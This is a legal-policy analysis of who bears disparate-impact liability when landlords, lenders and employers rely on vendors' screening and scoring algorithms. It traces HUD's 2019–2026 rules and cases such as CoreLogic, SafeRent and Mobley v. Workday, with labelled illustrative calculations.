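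The strict reading would have pushed customers towards the largest vendor. A dominant developer that had never tested its model could have offered its customers protection that a small developer with a carefully tested model could not. On a loose reading, any well-known vendor would have qualified. HUD's explanation supports both readings, because it describes the model in one place as "standard in the industry" and in another only as the responsibility of a recognized third party. HUD asked the public which terms it should define, but its examples included neither "recognized third party" nor "industry standards".

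### Why HUD wanted plaintiffs to sue the vendor

HUD expected plaintiffs to sue the vendor instead of the landlord or lender using its model. It reasoned that a successful suit against the vendor would remove the disparity from the whole industry, rather than just stop one company from using the model. HUD added that a user may be unable to defend a model it cannot see, "even where a perfectly rational reason exists for its use".

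The arguments for the proposal are serious. A landlord that cannot explain a vendor's model may pay to settle a case even though the model is sound. HUD also called models an "invaluable tool" for extending credit to underserved communities. If lenders returned to human judgment for fear of litigation, some people the law protects might lose access to credit.

HUD's argument depends on the vendor being liable, but HUD proposed nothing to make vendors liable. Rieke, Koepke and Janardan (2019), in *Comments to the Department of Housing and Urban Development on Disparate Impact*, warned of an "accountability black hole". Writing for Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, they noted that the Fair Housing Act does not clearly cover every model vendor. EFF described the case law as sparse and cited a ruling from earlier in 2019 in which a federal judge in Connecticut held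 that a tenant-screening company could be liable.

Other parts of the proposal would have made it harder to sue vendors. A plaintiff would have had to plead that the challenged practice was the "direct cause" of the disparity. A vendor could have replied that the landlord made the decision, while a landlord who was sued would have blamed the vendor. A vendor might also have been able to use the proxy defense, if it could persuade a court that it "used" its own model.

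Suing the vendor would also be difficult in practice. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2019) observed that plaintiffs have no way to know which algorithms companies use on them. A rejected tenant might have to sue the landlord just to learn the vendor's name, and the landlord could then ask the court to dismiss the case. Even a plaintiff who identified the right vendor would probably face a trade secrets objection. EFF expected courts to let the plaintiff's lawyers inspect the model only under a nondisclosure order, so other customers and the public would learn little about its flaws.

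Some vendors already shared deployers' liability through contracts. According to Rieke and colleagues, many prominent vendors, including the credit-scoring company FICO, indemnify their customers, agreeing to cover their legal losses. They do so because the customers are ultimately responsible for obeying discrimination law. If the law excuses the customer, the vendor has no losses to cover and one less reason to worry about its model's effects.

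### A proxy made from two harmless inputs

The proxy defense had a technical flaw because inputs that are not proxies individually can form one in combination. EFF used penguins as an example. Many birds cannot fly and many birds live in Antarctica, so neither fact alone identifies a penguin, but the two together do because penguins are the only flightless birds there.

The same thing can happen to tenants. In an invented example, 100 applicants born abroad and 100 born in the United States apply for apartments. A screening model checks whether each applicant's credit file is less than five years old and whether the applicant has worked for more than ten years. It rejects everyone who meets both conditions, treating the combination as a sign of a false identity.

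| | New credit file | Long career | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad (100 people) | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Born in the U.S. (100 people) | 47 | 47 | 2 |
| Share born abroad among people with the trait | 52% | 52% | 95% |

Half of all applicants were born abroad. The length of an applicant's work history or the age of their credit file alone barely improves a guess about where they were born, but the two together almost determine the answer, because people who moved to the country in mid-career have long work histories and new credit files. The model passes 60 of the applicants born abroad and 98 of the others, a ratio of 0.61. National origin is a protected characteristic under the Fair Housing Act.

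The landlord could nevertheless have disclosed the two inputs and shown that neither is a close proxy. On its most natural reading, the proxy defense would then have been satisfied if the model also predicted fraud reasonably well overall. HUD described the defendant's task as breaking the model down "piece-by-piece" and showing that each factor could not be the cause. A plaintiff might have argued that a combination of inputs is itself a factor, but would first have had to discover that the model used a combination.

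A list of inputs would not have revealed the rule in the example. The Santa Fe Institute, a research center, objected in a comment that a defendant could name the inputs while refusing to disclose what the algorithm did with them. Outside auditors need at least "black box access", which lets them see a model's inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. Four test applications, one for each combination of the two inputs, would expose the rule, but the proxy defense gave plaintiffs no right to submit them.

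Rieke and colleagues also raised the opposite problem, that a harmless model could lose the defense because one input correlated with race. HUD had not defined "close proxy" or explained how to measure one, so judges would have had to settle statistical disputes on which experts might disagree. This uncertainty would have hurt defendants too and undercut HUD's aim of giving companies clearer guidance.

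Bias can also enter a model without any proxy among its inputs, and to find it someone has to test the model's results. Rieke and colleagues gave the example of facial recognition systems that recognize white faces better because developers trained them mostly on pictures of white men.

### Whether anyone would have studied the results

Critics mainly objected that companies would stop examining the models they used. Rieke and colleagues wrote that immunity for users of third-party models would "disincentivize covered entities from fully understanding and testing the models". EFF added that these users would no longer have a reason to press vendors to avoid discriminatory results. The Center for Responsible Lending (2019), a consumer group, called the defenses a safe harbor for "the entire lending and insurance industry".

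EFF also cited a study of online mortgage applications, in which Black and Latino borrowers paid about 5.3 basis points (0.053 percentage points) more in interest than similar borrowers. On a $300,000 loan, that is about $160 a year. A borrower is unlikely to notice it, and a lender would find it only by comparing thousands of loans. If neither the lender nor the vendor has a reason to make that comparison, the overcharge continues.

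Proposed section 100.5(d) would have made the comparison harder. It stated that nothing in HUD's fair housing regulations "requires or encourages" companies to collect data on race or other protected traits, and a court could not have held the absence of such data against a company. HUD tied this clause to the Supreme Court's warning about racial quotas. But a landlord who does not know where applicants were born cannot see that a model passes 60 of one group and 98 of the other. Rieke and colleagues pointed out that banks, hospitals, housing providers and employers routinely collect or infer race data to find such gaps.

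The prediction about testing remains unconfirmed because the defenses never took effect, though industry complaints lend it some support. American Banker's *HUD finalizes contentious revamp of fair lending rule with one tweak* reported in 2020 that smaller lenders found regulation in this area too burdensome, and that companies may pay for analyses of their own business to detect and avoid suspicious patterns. Those analyses, which are a real expense for a small lender, are the testing that critics feared losing.

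EPIC opposed safe harbors until baseline standards existed, but as a compromise it proposed that any defendant who relied on a vendor or an outside reviewer should have to disclose the model's factors, logic and weights to the plaintiff. A landlord whose vendor refused to release them would lose the defense, so landlords would have a reason to prefer vendors willing to disclose them. The requirement would reveal information that a vendor was withholding. It would help less if nobody had tested the model, although a plaintiff with the weights could at least hire someone to test it.

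### The prediction defense that HUD kept in 2020

HUD (2023) reported that it received about 45,000 comments on the 2019 proposal and that most opposed the changes. HUD removed all three algorithm defenses from the final rule of September 2020, calling them "unnecessarily broad", as quoted in the ABA Banking Journal, a bankers' association magazine. HUD also expected the law on AI to develop further and thought it "premature at this time to more directly address algorithms", according to National Mortgage News' *HUD finalizes contentious revamp of fair lending rule with one tweak*.

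HUD replaced them with what lawyers called the outcome prediction defense. It covered any practice "intended to predict an occurrence of an outcome" if the prediction served a valid interest. The defendant had to show that the predicted outcome did not have a disparate impact on a protected class "compared to similarly situated individuals". HUD explained that a defendant could do this by showing that its predictive analysis had assessed risk accurately.

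On that reading, the defense depends on whether the same score corresponds to the same risk in each group. If 30% of tenants rated high-risk miss rent in both groups, the score is equally accurate for both, and the landlord has a defense even if the model rejects far more people from one group. If the rate is 30% in one group but only 10% in the other, the score overstates the second group's risk and the defense fails.

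This was a considerable change from 2019. A landlord would have had to compare results by group to establish the defense, even if it had bought the model. The plaintiff could still defeat the defense by finding a less discriminatory practice that achieved the same result without materially greater cost, but would usually have had to do so without access to the model. *HUD issues final rule on disparate impact* (2020), from CDIA, a trade group for credit-data companies, predicted that cases about scoring models would depend on whether the plaintiff could find such an alternative.

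New America's *HUD's New Rule Paves the Way for Rampant Algorithmic Discrimination* argued that the replacement still covered algorithms and would make it particularly hard for their victims to sue. HUD later concluded that the defense would in practice have exempted most insurance and many lending practices from disparate impact claims.

The 2020 rule would also have limited civil penalties in cases based only on discriminatory effects. HUD could have sought them only if the defendant had committed another kind of housing discrimination within the previous five years.

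### The injunction, and the return of the 2013 rule

At the request of two fair housing organizations, a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the 2020 rule on October 25, 2020, the day before it was due to take effect. The judge, Mastroianni (2020), wrote in *Memorandum and Order Regarding Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that he knew of no judicial decision that contained the outcome prediction defense. He thought that this and other changes risked "effectively neutering disparate impact liability", and that HUD had not justified them adequately.

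In his preliminary ruling, Mastroianni found only that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the rule was arbitrary and capricious. He did not decide whether it conflicted with the Fair Housing Act, or whether HUD should have sought public comment on the outcome prediction defense before adopting it. He also thought both sides had exaggerated, since some of the language the plaintiffs attacked came directly from *Inclusive Communities*. No court ever ruled on the vendor-reliance defense proposed in 2019.

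After a change of administration, HUD restored the 2013 standard in a rule that took effect on May 1, 2023, and declined to create any exemptions or safe harbors. It argued that the 2013 standard encourages defendants to look for a less discriminatory alternative when a practice causes a disparity, without excessively burdening their legitimate interests.

### The 2026 proposal to remove the regulation

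On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed to delete section 100.500. Williams (2026), in *HUD Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Regulations in New Proposal*, contrasted this with the first Trump administration's attempt to replace the standard. This time HUD would leave the test to the courts.

HUD gave two main reasons for the change besides the president's 2025 order against disparate-impact liability. The first was that case law keeps developing, so the regulation no longer reflects it accurately. The second was that the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges need not defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. HUD allowed 30 days for comments instead of its usual minimum of 60 because it said the change would not "affect any rights or obligations".

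HUD had not issued a final rule on section 100.500 as of August 10, 2026, so the 2013 standard was still in force. In a supplemental notice that day, HUD still described the January document as a proposed rule that "would remove" the regulation. HUD also proposed deleting similar provisions from its rules for recipients of federal funds, and reopened comments for 60 days on that plan only. Some lawyers had already treated the January proposal as final. The law firm Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026), published a week after the proposal, referred to a 2026 rescission.

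In the August notice, HUD objected that liability can arise from disparities that a funding recipient "may not even know about without investigation", so a recipient that wants to avoid the risk must pay for an impact analysis and is under pressure to take race into account. HUD and its critics therefore agree that disparate impact liability makes organizations examine their effects, but HUD sees this as a cost and a step towards racial balancing, while Upturn and EFF see it as the way anyone finds out that a model discriminates.

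### How leaving the test to courts differs from a safe harbor

Deleting the regulation would not excuse a landlord who relied on a vendor. The landlord would have to defend its practice under the Fair Housing Act without being sure how judges would interpret the Act, whereas under a safe harbor it would know before any lawsuit what it must do to be protected.

Much of the test would probably stay the same. According to HUD's 2023 account, the 2013 rule largely codified what courts were already doing. Every federal appeals court that had considered the question before then had accepted disparate impact claims, and many used the three steps. But courts varied on some details, including who must prove that a better alternative exists, which matters a great deal for bought models. As the Texas litigation showed, HUD's rule puts that burden on the plaintiff. Without the rule, a judge could put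 it on the landlord, who would then need to know what alternatives the vendor had tried.

Other judges may demand more from plaintiffs. Mastroianni cited a 2017 decision by the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that required plaintiffs to allege from the start that a policy was "arbitrary and unnecessary". A landlord with buildings in several states could face different tests for the same model.

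*Loper Bright* also makes it harder for HUD to offer a reliable safe harbor in future. If HUD revived the 2019 defense, a judge hearing a private lawsuit could reject it on the ground that the Fair Housing Act contains no such defense. A landlord who had stopped testing because of HUD's rule could then be held liable. Commenters told HUD in 2018 that only Congress could create safe harbors from the Act, and their argument is stronger now.

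A landlord can still blame the vendor's model in court, but a judge can consider what the landlord knew, whether it asked for test results and whether it could have bought a better model. The 2019 proposal would have made those questions largely irrelevant.

How often landlords have to answer disparate impact claims depends on who sues. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) told landlords that HUD would prioritize claims of intentional discrimination. Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general said in September 2026 guidance that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in housing and lending, remain enforceable and that they will keep enforcing them. In other states, a landlord's main reason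 to test a purchased model may be the risk that a rejected tenant will sue.

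## Tenant screening: whether the screening company is liable

In 2019, HUD proposed excusing landlords who relied on a vendor's model, on the assumption that rejected tenants could sue the vendor instead. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit made such suits harder on February 20, 2026, when it ruled for CoreLogic, a tenant-screening company, in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). The Connecticut Fair Housing Center and a tenant, Carmen Arroyo, had brought the lawsuit. In 2019, EFF had cited an early ruling in the case as a sign that vendors could be liable.

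### How CrimSAFE produces a "lease decision"

The case concerned CrimSAFE, which searches a database of more than half a billion criminal records and filters the results using settings the landlord chooses in advance. It does not predict how a tenant will behave.

The *Memorandum of Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, 2023) describes CrimSAFE's settings as a grid with 36 rows for types of offence and four columns for felony convictions, felony charges, other convictions and other charges. In each of the 144 boxes, the landlord enters a *lookback period*, the number of years for which such a record counts against an applicant. The maximum is 99 years for a conviction and seven for a charge. If a landlord enters 5, CrimSAFE reports a matching record from three years ago but not one from eight years ago.

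When someone applies, the landlord's staff enter the person's name, date of birth and address. CrimSAFE finds matching records, discards those outside the landlord's settings and returns a report almost instantly. The report gives one result for credit and another for criminal history under the heading "Lease Decision". If any record remains, the default result is "Record(s) Found". In the case before the court, this was followed by an instruction to verify that the records applied to the applicant and to proceed under the landlord's own screening policies. The landlord can change this wording, and can accept the applicant anyway.

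By default, CrimSAFE users can open the underlying records. WinnResidential, which managed more than 120,000 apartments, turned this off for its on-site staff because its executives feared that personal interests, such as leasing commissions, would influence the staff's decisions. The employee who dealt with an applicant therefore saw only that CrimSAFE had found something.

CoreLogic's contract made WinnResidential solely responsible for using the reports lawfully, and CoreLogic trained landlords' staff to check the records. But it marketed CrimSAFE as a tool that "relieves your staff from the burden of interpreting criminal search results" and delivers an "accept/decline leasing decision". A landlord that bought CrimSAFE to avoid interpreting criminal records had little reason to check them.

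### Mikhail Arroyo's application

In July 2015, an accident left Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail with a brain injury and unable to walk or talk. By April 2016 he was well enough to leave his nursing home, and she applied for him to live with her in a Connecticut building that WinnResidential managed. The property manager ran his details through CrimSAFE on April 26 and saw "Record(s) Found". She told Carmen Arroyo that the company had rejected him and gave her CoreLogic's phone number.

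The record was a shoplifting charge from Pennsylvania that had not led to a conviction. Carmen Arroyo did not learn this until December. CoreLogic at first refused to release the file without a power of attorney, which her son no longer had the capacity to grant. It later agreed to accept the court certificate that made her his conservator, but her copies lacked a visible seal. Once WinnResidential told her about the charge, she got it withdrawn within about four months. WinnResidential accepted her son in June 2017, fourteen months after rejecting him.

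By then she had complained to a Connecticut civil rights agency. In its answer, WinnResidential admitted that it did not know "the facts behind the criminal background findings". It said it hired a vendor to run the checks and had "trust" in the results. But WinnResidential's executives could have opened the full record at any time, so its ignorance was not due to a complicated model or a secretive vendor.

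WinnResidential had also received a warning. On April 4, 2016, HUD issued guidance that a landlord could not justify a policy of excluding people because of arrests without convictions. CoreLogic emailed the guidance to its customers on April 15, and a WinnResidential vice president replied the next day that she would discuss it with the legal department. Ten days later, WinnResidential rejected Arroyo over an unproven charge.

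### Why CoreLogic won

After a trial, the district court ruled in July 2023 that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic because CoreLogic did not make housing unavailable. The Second Circuit rejected this as a test of whether the Act applies. The Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home because of race or national origin, and the court held that the Act "does not exclude any class of defendants". A screening company can therefore be liable if the plaintiff proves every element of the claim.

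Arroyo failed to prove causation, which is part of the first of the three burden-shifting steps. The judges relied on *Bank of America Corp. v. City of Miami* (2017), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act requires a "direct relation" between the defendant's conduct and the injury, not just foreseeable harm. The Second Circuit interprets this to mean that the injury must occur at the first link in the causal chain after the conduct.

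In this case, the landlord, WinnResidential, made several choices that came between CoreLogic's product and the rejection. It chose which records counted and for how long, which employees could read them, what message went with the report, whether to investigate further, and whether to accept the applicant. CoreLogic had told its customers that these choices were theirs. The judges agreed with the district court that no landlord using CrimSAFE "could reasonably believe that CoreLogic makes housing decisions for them".

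Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have stopped landlords from screening applicants based on old records or unproven charges. The judges answered that federal law permits CoreLogic to report charges less than seven years old, and that holding it liable for what landlords do with them would extend liability too far. She also relied on the *cat's paw* theory, under which an employer can be liable if the manager who fires someone acts on a biased supervisor's report. The judges thought the theory did not apply because WinnResidential had applied its own policies and was not a "mere conduit" for CoreLogic's.

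The judges did not decide whether WinnResidential's policies had an unlawful disparate impact, but they dismissed the Connecticut Fair Housing Center's claim because an organisation cannot gain the right to sue by spending money to oppose a defendant. That rule makes it harder for advocacy groups to bring such cases.

There is a good practical argument for protecting a company that sells a filter. CoreLogic sold both an unfiltered search, CrimCHECK, and a filtered one, CrimSAFE. For the same pool of applicants over the same period, CrimCHECK reported criminal records for 14% and CrimSAFE for 6%. If the law made CoreLogic liable for the filtered search but not the unfiltered one, it might sell only the unfiltered one, and landlords would see records for more than twice as many people.

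But CoreLogic could also have kept the filter and removed the settings that landlords would find hardest to defend. It let every customer count unproven charges for up to seven years, although HUD had advised that landlords could not justify a policy of excluding people on that basis. Federal permission to report a charge does not settle whether a landlord may reject someone because of it. Removing those settings would have changed screening for all CrimSAFE users at once, which was the reason HUD gave in 2019 for wanting plaintiffs to sue vendors.

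### Would the same reasoning protect a vendor's own score?

Many screening products give each applicant a score instead of filtering records. The vendor decides what counts and how much, while the landlord chooses only the lowest score it will accept. The landlord still controls who reads the report and whether to approve the applicant. If any later choice by the landlord breaks the chain of causation, the vendor of a score would win too, as long as someone at the landlord's office makes the final decision.

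That reading is too broad because it would also protect insurers. The Second Circuit cited cases about insurers to support its view that the Act reaches beyond landlords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in the CoreLogic appeal in November 2023, explains the reasoning in one of them. A lender will not lend on an uninsured house, so an insurer that refuses cover can prevent the buyer from getting the house. The lender decides after the insurer does and could waive its own requirement, so the insurer could not be liable if a later decision by another company always protected the earlier one.

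The opinion is better read more narrowly, because CoreLogic supplied accurate records in response to WinnResidential's own criteria, and the judges stressed that the landlord's policies "did not originate with CoreLogic". A proprietary score is different because the vendor writes most of the policy.

In an invented example, 50% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants score above 600, while 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants score above 500. A landlord with a cut-off of 600 accepts Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants. Lowering the cut-off to 500 raises the ratio to three quarters. The landlord's choice affects the size of the gap, but the vendor's weights produce a gap at both cut-offs, so it would be odd to say that only the landlord caused it.

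The ruling also allows a different result on different evidence, because the Second Circuit treats causation as a finding of fact and overturns it only for clear error. A plaintiff who could show at trial that landlords almost always follow a vendor's score would have a much better case than Arroyo had.

The Justice Department argued that CoreLogic's lack of control over the final decision was relevant but "should not be determinative". It said a court could examine how often landlords depart from CrimSAFE's recommendations and how CoreLogic markets the product. It also noted that the product would have little value if it did not influence landlords.

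It also identified choices CoreLogic had made itself. In 2020, the district court had noted that CrimSAFE put some traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism, so a landlord could not exclude vandals without also excluding those drivers. This would be a good argument for a driver rejected because of that category, but it did not help Arroyo, whose charge was for theft.

The department's approach suits scoring models because it measures how much landlords rely on the vendor, but it is legally weak. The department argued that it should be enough if a product "predictably will cause" a significant disparity. Its brief did not cite *Bank of America*, which held that foreseeability is not enough, and the Second Circuit then based its decision on that case.

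### *Louis v. SafeRent*: a score the landlord could not change

A lawsuit in Massachusetts challenged a proprietary score. The defendant was the same company, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, by then renamed SafeRent Solutions.

Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment in 2021. The voucher covered about 69% of her rent, and she had references showing she had paid on time or early for 16 years, according to *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* (Bedayn, 2024). The management company, Metropolitan, rejected her because her SafeRent Score was too low. When she appealed, it replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". She ended up in an apartment that cost $200 more a month.

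Louis, another voucher holder named Monica Douglas, and a local non-profit sued both companies. According to their complaint, the score runs from 200 to 800 and draws on credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and evictions, but leaves out the value of a voucher. Landlords choose a minimum score, and SafeRent returns a recommendation to accept, decline or accept with conditions. Landlords cannot change the algorithm, and SafeRent does not disclose how it weights each factor, so landlords set the minimum without knowing what the score measures.

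SafeRent asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that landlords, not SafeRent, make housing decisions. Judge Kelley (2023) refused in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, six days after the Connecticut court had ruled for CoreLogic. At this stage she had to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, and the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that SafeRent "effectively controls the decision". She distinguished the Connecticut ruling because it had followed a trial and concerned a different product.

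The defendants also objected that the plaintiffs had no figures on the people who had applied for these apartments. The complaint relied on national credit data, in which the median score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. The objection was fair, because one landlord's applicants may differ from the national population, but Kelley found the figures sufficient to start a case. The plaintiffs could not have known the weights, because SafeRent kept them secret, and Kelley would not penalize the plaintiffs for an "informational disadvantage". Secrecy therefore did not help SafeRent at this point, whereas under HUD's 2019 proposal a landlord could have cited its own lack of access as part of its defense.

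Metropolitan also remained a defendant. Kelley held that because both companies had chosen to rely on the credit scores, it did not matter that neither had created the inequalities behind them.

According to the complaint, another landlord had rejected Douglas after a SafeRent screening but reversed its decision when she appealed. This weakens the claim that SafeRent controlled the outcome. Metropolitan's statement that it "cannot override" the result seems to describe its own policy, not a limit of the software. A court that read the Second Circuit's CoreLogic ruling strictly could treat the refusal to hear appeals as the landlord's choice and excuse SafeRent, but that ruling does not bind courts in Massachusetts.

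Kelley also allowed claims under Massachusetts law, which protects voucher holders and makes it unlawful to "aid" or "abet" housing discrimination. A ban on aiding fits screening vendors well because it applies when someone else makes the final decision. She dismissed only the consumer protection claims, because the plaintiffs had not alleged sufficiently egregious conduct.

SafeRent settled in March 2024 without admitting fault, and the court gave final approval that November. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* reports a total of up to $2.275 million, made up of up to $1.175 million for rejected applicants and $1.1 million for legal fees and costs. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024), the court will supervise the agreement for five years.

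For those five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score or an accept/decline recommendation for voucher holders unless civil rights experts have validated the model for fairness. It can still send background information. Landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant does not currently receive a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). Bedayn reports that a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any new screening score SafeRent develops.

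These terms give SafeRent a reason to pay for an outside audit only if it wants to sell scores for voucher holders again or introduce a new score. Otherwise it can stop scoring voucher holders. The restriction on the existing score does not help Black applicants without vouchers, whose credit histories raise the same concern. Because the case ended before trial, no court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

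### When each company can blame the other

The CoreLogic ruling excuses a screening vendor from liability because the landlord makes the rental decision, while HUD's vendor-reliance proposal would have excused the landlord because the vendor designed the model. Whether both defenses could apply against the same applicant depends on the screening product.

| Product | Who sets the criteria | Vendor's excuse: the landlord decided | Landlord's excuse: the vendor designed the model |
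|---|---|---|---|
| CrimSAFE | Mostly the landlord | Succeeded in 2026 | Weak, because the landlord chose the settings |
| Proprietary score | The vendor, except for the cut-off | Succeeds if the landlord's final decision is enough | Strong under the 2019 proposal if the vendor set industry standards |

CoreLogic was protected because WinnResidential had chosen the CrimSAFE criteria, but that same fact would have undermined a claim by WinnResidential that it merely relied on a vendor. As long as both companies' liability depends on who set the criteria, at least one of them has to answer for the result.

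The gap opens when the law applies different tests to the vendor and the landlord. Suppose a court holds the vendor liable only if it made the final decision, and a statute holds the landlord liable only if it designed the model. Louis would then lose against SafeRent because Metropolitan had rejected her, and against Metropolitan because SafeRent had built the score. Both defenses would be true, and she could hold neither company liable. Neither would have a financial reason to test the score, as in the cell of the earlier table where the law excuses both.

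No court has combined the two rules in this way, and HUD abandoned its half in 2020. But courts and a legislature could create the gap unintentionally, if courts limit how far the Fair Housing Act reaches vendors and the legislature writes a defense for landlords. Anyone who drafts such a defense should first establish that applicants can sue the vendor, which is less certain since the CoreLogic ruling, at least in the Second Circuit (New York, Connecticut and Vermont).

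The CoreLogic ruling left the landlord, WinnResidential, open to liability. WinnResidential had already paid $50,000 to settle the complaint to the state agency and agreed to train its staff in fair housing law. That complaint sought an accommodation for Mikhail Arroyo's disability, so the settlement did not address whether WinnResidential's criminal-record policy discriminated by race or national origin.

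Even so, that legal exposure may cost a landlord less than checking the records would. In 2018, WinnResidential's settings produced disqualifying records in 762 searches, or 2.2% of its applicants. If one of those cases a year settled for $50,000, the cost would be about $66 per flagged applicant. Having a senior manager spend an hour reading each file and calling the applicant could easily cost as much.

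## Hiring software: the employer's duty and the vendor as agent

Unlike landlords under HUD's 2013 rule, employers have had instructions since 1978 on what evidence to get from a vendor to justify relying on its scores. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, the source of the four-fifths guideline, an employer that buys a test remains responsible for its validity. Since 2024, a federal judge in California has also let job applicants pursue the vendor, in Derek Mobley's case against Workday.

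### What an employer can borrow from a test publisher

Under the guidelines, as set out in the eCFR, a selection procedure with an adverse impact generally counts as discrimination unless the employer has *validated* it, meaning shown with data that it is related to job performance. The employer can use a validation study from the test's publisher or another employer instead of running its own, on three conditions.

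First, the study must clearly show that the test is valid. Second, job analyses must show that the people in the study do substantially the same major work as the people in the employer's job. Third, the study must include an analysis of whether the test is fair to each race, sex and ethnic group that forms a significant part of the relevant labor market. An employer that cannot feasibly study fairness itself may use a study without this fairness analysis until better evidence appears.

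Suppose a vendor has validated a model on call-center staff at three banks, and a hospital wants to use it to hire receptionists. The hospital would first have to compare the two jobs. That costs much less than a new study, but the hospital can do it only if the vendor reveals which jobs it studied. Employers should therefore confirm before buying that the vendor has the evidence and will share it.

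The guidelines also bar an employer from offering as evidence a test's name, promotional literature, figures on how many companies use the test, testimonials, or the seller's credentials. The general reputation of a test or its publisher never counts. HUD's 2019 vendor-reliance defense, by contrast, depended on the vendor's standing in its industry.

Two technical provisions of the guidelines matter more for AI models than they did for paper tests. Under the first, evidence that justifies using a test as a pass/fail screen may not justify using it to rank applicants, as many AI tools do. The second warns against relying on the statistical weights that best fit one sample, because chance inflates their apparent accuracy. One remedy the guidelines suggest is cross-validation, which means testing the weights on people outside the original sample, so a vendor's accuracy figure from its model's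 own training data does not qualify.

An employer also gains little by not recording how its procedures affect each race, sex and ethnic group. It should keep such records, and if it has none and employs fewer people from a group than the labor market would suggest, federal agencies may infer an adverse impact. HUD's 2019 proposal, by contrast, would have forbidden courts to hold missing data against a company.

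The rule for employment agencies comes closest to a rule for AI vendors. An agency that devises a selection procedure at an employer's request must check it for adverse impact and, if it finds any, comply with the guidelines, even if the employer never asked for validation. The employer also remains responsible, so neither company can avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

### Whether the guidelines will survive

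On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unlawful. It acknowledged that they were "still in effect today". It mainly argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

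The office also makes a practical complaint that is harder to dismiss. For a study that correlates test scores with job performance, the guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation. Few small employers could assemble these or judge whether a vendor had done so.

The office's alternative goes much further than shortening the list. It would presume that aptitude tests and similar procedures are job-related, so employers would be liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices. For a model bought from a vendor, this would work much like a vendor-reliance defense, because the employer would need only a plausible link between the score and the job, which a sales brochure can supply. The presumption also fits poorly with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which put the burden of proof back on the employer, because it would in effect return that burden to the plaintiff.

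The opinion does not bind courts. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advised employers that they can still face disparate impact claims under Title VII, but that defendants will probably use the department's arguments. Federal agencies have begun to act on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, removed the guidelines from its regulations in a rule that took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis. OPM still requires federal hiring procedures to be job-related and professionally developed.

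For private employers, the EEOC's version matters most. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) listed its rescission among ten planned actions in July, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The Labor Department has its own version, which was still in the eCFR on June 16, 2026, so the EEOC could not remove every version by acting alone.

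Rescission would leave Title VII and *Albemarle* in place, so employers would still have to justify a test that produced a disparity. But they would lose the federal list of what to demand from a vendor and what to refuse, which purchasing staff can cite when a salesperson offers testimonials instead of a study.

Neither the guidelines nor the Justice Department's opinion covers age discrimination. The claim that has gone furthest against Workday is about age.

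### *Mobley v. Workday*, order by order

No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. The rulings so far decide whether the plaintiffs have alleged enough to continue, which laws apply and who may join.

Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because, according to Proskauer, he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency. He amended it to argue that Workday was either an indirect employer or an agent of the employers that used its platform. In April 2024, the EEOC filed a brief supporting him.

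In July 2024, Lin accepted the agent theory in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Title VII defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination have parallel clauses. She again rejected the employment-agency theory because Title VII reserves that term for businesses that regularly find workers for employers or jobs for workers, and Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday was one. Workforce Bulletin notes that she did not rule on the indirect-employer theory. She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims over race, age and disability continue.

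In May 2025, after four more plaintiffs over forty had joined Mobley, Lin granted preliminary certification of a nationwide *collective* under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA). In a collective, unlike an ordinary class action, other applicants receive notice and take part only if they opt in. Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), a summary of the order, notes that Workday's customers use its tools in different ways and that some can switch features on or off. Lin still held that one question was common to all of them: whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on applicants over forty. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that Workday can try to show after discovery that the applicants' situations are too different for a joint case.

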